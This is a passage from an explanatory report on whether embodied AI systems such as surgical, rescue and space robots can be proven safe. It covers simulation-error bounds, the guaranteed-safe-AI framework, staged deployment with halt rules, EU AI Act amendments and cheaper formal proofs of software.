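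The method therefore pays only if engineers can limit the model errors without counting real failures. Sometimes they can. Suppose 10% of simulated patients have scarred tissue, hospital records put the real share at 15%, and the robot fails in 1% of such operations and no others. The environment-model error is then

(0.15 − 0.10) × 0.01 = 0.0005

The records are easy to collect without harming any patient. He and colleagues suggest a general version of this calculation, which estimates how much more or less common each scenario is in reality than in the simulator. It can correct only for conditions that the simulator includes. The 1% also comes from simulated scar tissue, so any mistake in how that tissue tears counts as machine-model or environment-model error and needs its own limit.

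In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compared a simple mathematical model of a small wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator had no randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. Their method sets a formal upper limit on the average difference between the two models for every state and command, and the new controller allows for that difference.

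The guarantee applies only to the simulator, which the researchers assume is close to reality. Replacing the simulator with a real robot would be difficult, because the method repeats each command many times from each of many starting states. With 1,000 states, 10 commands and 100 repetitions, it would need a million trials. At one minute per trial, that is almost two years of continuous work. A laboratory might manage this with a wheeled robot, but not with a surgical robot operating on a patient, because nobody can return the patient's tissue to the same state 100 times.

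The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that guarantees from virtual tests often fail to transfer outside the laboratory. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes how much of a safety property does transfer as an open research question.

### The authors' answer on feasibility

The supplement by He and colleagues addresses feasibility for each phase of a machine's life. During development, engineers can train the AI model to avoid unsafe actions, restrict what the machine can physically do, and then learn from the rare failures that remain. For verification, the supplement refers back to the theorem and the candidate methods for each error. It includes no example in which engineers assign numbers to every term for a real machine.

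In their supplement, He and colleagues consider two kinds of change that can affect a machine in use. If its surroundings change, engineers can collect new data and adjust the simulator. The researchers expect this to be necessary only occasionally, because most features of an environment stay stable for long periods. If the software changes, engineers have to verify the machine again after each update, using importance sampling to speed up the work. The researchers know of no effective solution for updates that anyone has put into practice.

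Most of the practical examples in He and colleagues' paper come from driving, where these answers are most plausible. Cars drive millions of miles on public roads, companies report crashes, and researchers have used recorded traffic to build realistic simulators. The paper has no worked examples from surgery, rescue or spaceflight.

| Field | Real data that could limit the model errors | What is missing |
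|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Patients' scans, hospital records and videos of operations | How living tissue responds to a robot that chooses its own cuts |
| Rescue | Recordings from exercises and a few disasters | A stable set of conditions to sample from, since every site differs |
| Spacecraft | Precise physics, hardware tests and data from earlier flights | Repeated flights of the same craft in the same conditions |

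Of the three fields, surgery is the most like driving, because hospitals perform similar operations every day. In rescue, nobody knows how likely the next collapsed building is to have a particular layout, which is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. A team could still state a risk for one type of site, such as a single-storey house after an earthquake, and make no claim about others.

Errors in a simulation's model can be much larger than its sampling error, as they were for the Schiaparelli Mars lander. Its engineers simulated so many landings that they could have reported a small sampling error, but their parachute model was incomplete.

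He and colleagues criticise quantitative risk assessment, an older method, because it relies on expert judgment and different experts get different results. They argue that their own approach is more objective because it samples scenarios from a precise model of the real world. Where no such model exists, however, someone has to use expert judgment to estimate the model errors. A bound that depends on this estimate can still be useful if the engineers state it openly, but they have not proved the estimate itself.

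### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a quantitative guarantee in their framework for "guaranteed safe AI", and each of the framework's three parts has a counterpart in the proposal by He and colleagues.

| Part | Counterpart in He and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|
| World model | The scenario probabilities P(x; φ, π) |
| Safety specification | The function f and the threshold θ |
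| Verifier | The proof for Ω and the statistics for the rest |

The guarantee may be a proof that the AI always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The two groups therefore agree that proving a low failure rate can be acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges in support of quantified safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, without proof that any particular bridge could never fall.

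Dalrymple and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about the world model. He and colleagues want a simulator learned from data, because explicit assumptions are hard to write and lead to overcautious limits. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. They put a trained black-box simulator at level 1, just above having no model, because a learned model can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations and nobody can inspect its assumptions. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model.

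More recent work mostly supports that concern. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way the machine carries out a plan. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that a learned model moves the work of checking against reality but does not remove it. In Theorem 1, that work consists of limiting the environment-model error.

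*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the AI learns a predictive model and builds a simpler, symbolic version of it that verification tools can analyse. Researchers have already trained models for which they can measure the error introduced by simplification. As with the wheeled robot, however, the error between the two models does not measure how accurately either one represents the real world.

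Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a small modelling error grows over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a machine that is proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a surgical robot makes ten decisions a second for one minute, or 600 steps. With ε = 0.00001, the formula gives 0.994, so the risk could be as high as 0.006, twice the threshold in the example. Over a two-hour operation, ε would have to be about 4 in 100 million to keep the risk below 0.003. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every modelling error as a failure, although most would be harmless. Theorem 1 counts only errors that change the failure rate, so it can give a lower figure, but engineers then have to know which errors those are.

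Where nobody knows the probabilities, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The skull-base proof covered every direction in which the surgeon could push the tool. A spacecraft's designers could assume any thruster delay up to two seconds without estimating how often each delay occurs. This suits fields with little data, but a wide range makes the machine slow, the overcaution that He and colleagues want to avoid. Engineers can combine the two methods, using ranges for unknowns such as a thruster delay and probabilities for things they can count, such as scarred patients.

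ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as a large test of this framework. It aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs first. In its May 2026 plan, the agency judges timely international agreement on this less likely, and has moved £18 million from training AI models for this approach to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Better tools could enlarge Ω, but they would not provide the missing measurements of tissue, rubble or parachutes.

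### How close are the published figures?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to turn probabilistic guarantees into certificates. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions it applies to. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without access to its internal workings. This separates the engineering from the choice of threshold, which is a value judgment. He and colleagues do not specify who should make that choice. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system for cars.

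The tool makes many slightly altered copies of an input, such as a camera image, and records how close the network comes to a wrong answer on each. It fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the network would be wrong. On small networks, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

The certificate could show only a limited amount about a surgical robot, because it covers small changes to single inputs, whereas a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the margin of error, also requires a lot of data when failures are rare. A margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million sampled inputs, while about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001.

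*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) estimates that, for a robot controlled by a language model, the safeguards on users' instructions hold with a probability of 0.95, those on operating conditions with 0.90 and those on movement with 0.92. These estimates are illustrative and partly based on published experiments. Even if each one were proven, they would guarantee only that all three safeguards hold at least 77% of the time. At least one could therefore fail up to 23% of the time, which is more than 75 times the 0.003 allowed for the hypothetical surgical robot.

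## Should large-scale use wait for a guarantee?

He et al. want engineers to prove an upper limit on the failure rate of embodied AI systems before they are used on a large scale. Nobody has yet done this for a whole surgical operation, rescue or space mission. Waiting for the proof would prevent some accidents, but some people the machines could have helped would die or suffer in the meantime.

A guarantee cannot mean zero risk. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote in 2025 that "there is no perfect safety". They say setting the tolerable level of risk requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. Setting it too high gets people hurt, and setting it too low holds back innovation.

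Aviation supports both sides of the argument. At the 2022 level of risk, by the National Academies' figures, a person could fly on a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. But the Wright brothers accepted a far higher risk to their own lives, and powered flight might have come much later if they had not. The developers of a surgical robot, however, would be risking a patient's life rather than their own.

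### The case for waiting

A hospital can introduce a robot a year later than planned, but it cannot undo a death the robot causes. This is a good reason to wait if someone uses the time to collect evidence, for example in a trial. Otherwise the hospital faces the same decision a year later with no more information. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a rescue robot is held back and a casualty bleeds to death before anyone arrives.

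Shared software makes a small flaw much more dangerous. A surgeon with a habit that kills 1 patient in 10,000 would, at 200 operations a year, cause one death in about 50 years. If a learned policy with the same flaw had controlled all 1.84 million operations performed with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022, it would have killed about 180 people that year. Few hospitals would have had more than one of these deaths, so most would have had no reason to suspect the software. But a developer who found the flaw could correct every robot with one update, while surgeons have to unlearn a bad habit one at a time.

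He and colleagues also argue that accidents reduce public trust in these machines. The history of surgical robots only partly supports this. Despite the concerns and a surge in adverse event reports in 2013, teams worldwide performed more operations with two da Vinci models in 2022 than American surgeons had performed with all surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. However, patients may be less forgiving when a robot makes a fatal cut by its own decision.

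### What delay costs

Advocates of early use often point to patients who have no surgeon. Without a robot, their disease would go untreated, so even a robot much worse than a good surgeon could save lives. But today's experimental robots would not reach these patients. SRT-H and the rabbit system, for example, both need a surgeon to prepare the operation. A robot that could operate without a surgeon would need the most evidence, because nobody would be there to correct it.

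We can roughly estimate the harm from delay for patients who already have a surgeon. Suppose an autonomous robot could take over a tenth of those 1.84 million operations. Hsieh and Huang found 58 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations. At that rate, surgeon-controlled robots would have about 106 a year in that tenth.

| If the autonomous robot | Effect of delaying it by one year |
|---|---|
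| Halves the rate | 53 more injuries and deaths |
| Doubles the rate | 106 fewer injuries and deaths |

If these were the only two possibilities, immediate release would be the better choice only if halving were more than twice as likely as doubling. A trial of 3,600 operations would help tell the two robots apart. Three or more injuries or deaths would occur in about 79% of trials of the more dangerous robot and 9% of trials of the safer one. With 100 hospitals each performing one operation a week, the trial would take 36 weeks. If the robot turned out to be the safer one, releasing it immediately would have prevented about 37 injuries and deaths during that time. The delay is still reasonable, because it could avoid an additional 106 a year from the more dangerous robot. Waiting for a proof that has no delivery date would mean forgoing the safer robot's reduction of 53 a year indefinitely.

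The estimate is uncertain because many events go unreported and a better robot could not have prevented every reported one. It also assumes that the robot's performance stays the same.

Rescue robots provide the strongest case against waiting. The robots used at Fukushima and Pike River had no guarantee, but sending people instead would have exposed them to radiation or another explosion. An unproven robot is worth sending unless it could make things worse, for example by igniting gas or blocking a tunnel. Its developers should therefore test for those dangers first, even if they cannot say how likely the robot is to find anyone.

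Some space missions would be impractical if people had to make every decision. The Planetary Report describes ENDURANCE-R, a proposed Moon rover that would drive up to 2,000 km in three years, over 50 times as fast as Perseverance, NASA's latest Mars rover. It would average about 1.8 km a day, whereas Perseverance's two AI-planned drives covered 210 and 246 metres. A radio signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second, so the main obstacle to remote driving would probably be keeping operators and a working link available for three years. The Planetary Report also suggests that AI could keep a spacecraft hovering near an asteroid long enough to test ways of deflecting it.

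People make mistakes too. The National Academies note that a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss a warning and do the wrong thing. Almost all the bile duct injuries that Mascagni and colleagues described happened because surgeons misidentified the anatomy, so a robot that recognised it better could prevent many of them. But surgeons can also save an operation when a machine fails, as they did after many da Vinci system errors. A fair comparison must count the accidents that people prevent as well as those they cause.

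### Are spacecraft ready?

The most public recent dispute over autonomy in these fields concerns spacecraft. In the Space.com opinion article *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that satellite constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage and asks whether the industry will let AI help. The article was published on 3 August, and by 7 August it had a new title and significant revisions. In the revised version, Halliwell accepts that AI does not replace human oversight. Halliwell is a partner in a private equity firm that specialises in space and could benefit from wider use of such technology.

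SatNews (2026) reports that engineers and operators at an industry conference similarly agreed that people react too slowly to manage today's crowded orbits. Many of them presumably build or sell automated systems, but they could still be right about reaction times.

Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, takes the opposite view, concluding that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep human travellers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, makes the same case to investors. AI would do the heavy computation, while experts on the ground would remain "the ultimate decision makers". This could work for planning a satellite's activities for the next week, but not for a Mars landing, which is over before anyone on Earth knows it has begun. For such a landing, people have to decide before launch what the software may do.

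AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, aims to complete its Autonomy-1 mission "without a single command from the ground" after separation (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company has a commercial interest in succeeding because a mining fleet that needed few operators would be cheaper to run.

AstroForge lost its first craft, Odin, in 2025. The Space Review reports that Odin cost $3.5 million and may have been tumbling, unable to point its antennas at Earth. The company then planned to hire senior engineers with spacecraft experience, because its staff had worked more on rockets. By June 2026 it had finished building a 200 kg successor, DeepSpace-2, and planned to launch it that year, according to Aerospace America.

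A cheap probe far from other spacecraft mainly puts its owner's money at risk, so AstroForge has little reason to wait for a proof. It does have a reason to keep a working receiver on board, because DART's operators could not send commands even when they saw it wasting propellant. Completing a mission without commands would be an impressive demonstration, but even if Autonomy-1 succeeds, it will be only one trial.

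NASA is introducing onboard navigation more cautiously. Its AstroNav system would let deep-space craft update their own navigation instead of relying on ground stations. NASA plans to test it first as a technology demonstration on CAPSTONE 02, a lunar-orbit mission it aims to launch in late 2027.

### Wider use as evidence grows

Supervised use in narrow conditions is a middle course between immediate release and waiting for full proof. Many industries already require a "safety case", a document that sets out the evidence that a system's safeguards work. The National Academies stress that a safety case depends on defining where the system will operate, and holds only in conditions similar to those its designers considered. *Beyond the downlink*, a SpaceNews opinion article, urges spacecraft operators to act now, but recommends starting with limited actions that people can audit, such as capping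 power use, with human approval where communication allows.

For a robot that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Surgeon's role | Conditions | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves every cut | Clear anatomy, a few hospitals | About 300 operations without a dangerous plan, so the rate is below 1% |
| 2 | Watches and can interrupt | The same | About 3,600 operations without serious harm or a rescue by the surgeon |
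| 3 | Watches and can interrupt | Scarred tissue and more hospitals | A separate count for each new condition |
| 4 | Is nearby but supervises several robots | Only conditions in which surgeons have rarely had to intervene | Continued monitoring through a register of every operation |

Developers have to count interventions as well as injuries, because a good supervisor catches the robot's mistakes before they cause injuries. If the kidney robot's researchers had counted only damaged tumours and not the supervisor's requests for new plans, the robot would have seemed ready to work with much less supervision.

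Developers can also limit the damage from a shared flaw by sending each update to a few machines first. Suppose an update injures 1 patient in 1,000, and each of 5,000 robots performs five operations a week. If all the robots receive the update at once, it injures about 25 patients a week. If only 50 receive it, the expected number is one every four weeks. But with so few robots, the developer may need months to collect enough operations to detect a rarer flaw.

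The developer should decide in advance what would halt the programme. One possible rule is to stop if four patients suffer serious harm in the first 1,000 operations. A robot that matched the rate of 83 per 100,000 would have only about a 1% chance of triggering the rule by bad luck, but a robot five times as dangerous would have about a 40% chance of not triggering it.

Some single events should therefore be enough to stop every robot with the same software:

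- the robot cuts a structure it had marked as forbidden
- the safety monitor fails to intervene when it should have
- the robot works outside its approved conditions without raising an alarm
- investigators cannot explain a serious injury.

In surgery, a halt can mean that surgeons finish current operations by hand and start no new ones. A rescue team might put its robots back under remote control, because withdrawing them could leave casualties unfound. A spacecraft cannot halt in the middle of a landing. Its operators can only postpone later missions, so testing before launch is more important.

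### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It allows high-risk AI systems on the market, but their providers must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. A robot that cuts tissue would normally need that assessment. A separate list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, decides which responders to send first or sorts emergency patients by urgency. A rescue robot that assigns triage labels could fall under this list, while one that only drags casualties probably would not. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and neither of its lists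 names spacecraft.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and that member states had not finished setting up the bodies that would check compliance. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

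- 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include emergency calls and triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

The postponement delays the AI Act's additional requirements for high-risk systems but does not keep any machine off the market. A robot that satisfies European medical device law can go on sale before August 2028 without meeting those requirements.

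The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features that only add convenience or automation. A program that stops a surgical blade near an artery clearly has a safety purpose. The learned policy that moves the blade is a harder case, because its maker could call it automation, although it might still qualify as part of the device itself. Calling it automation may help the maker less under draft guidance. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the guidance would allow AI to be labelled high-risk because of realistic ways it could fail, whatever its stated purpose.

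Medical devices may face lighter regulation. Under the amendment, the Commission can already limit AI Act duties where product law gives equal protection. A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would change the device rules. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the bill would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in that section.

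No regulator in surgery, rescue or spaceflight appears to demand a mathematical proof that a machine is safe. The FDA usually compares a surgical robot with an older device, and NASA relies on testing and fault tolerance. Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* argues that victims of an autonomous spacecraft's failure might have no clear legal remedy, because the space treaties of the 1960s and 1970s assumed direct human control. The National Law Review adds that auditors cannot visit a data centre in orbit to inspect it. Inspectors cannot visit a spacecraft to check its learned controller either, so they would have to do most of their work before launch.

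### Cheaper proofs of software

Regulators may have been reluctant to demand proofs partly because they were so expensive, but their cost is falling quickly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make formal verification much cheaper. An AI model can write a proof, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker can reject it if any step is wrong. The model can then keep trying until the checker accepts a proof.

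In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* still described the human effort required for large projects as "prohibitively high". That October, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to Claude, but a proof checker's result does not depend on the company's opinion.

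The method started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see if any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that existing tests supplied the formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

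EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees for the 123 libraries cover only 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the code. They apply to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so this kind of proof would not have covered the Remote Agent's deadlock.

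Robots use similar libraries to read images, decompress data and decode messages. A proof could show that a surgical robot's image software will never crash, however damaged the file. The robot could still mistake the bile duct for the cystic duct in a valid image, because it is much harder to specify what counts as a bile duct than to specify that software must not crash. A proof about code also cannot establish how far scarred tissue will stretch, whether a pile of rubble will shift or whether a sensor's reading is correct. Engineers have to measure these things, and cheaper proofs do not reduce the cost of doing so.

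*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that people need to review and test specifications more carefully when AI writes the proofs. The computing costs are also high. But the monitor around a learned policy is usually a small program, and engineers can state what it must guarantee, such as a braking distance. As proofs become cheaper, regulators could reasonably require a proof for that monitor long before anyone can prove that a whole operation is safe.
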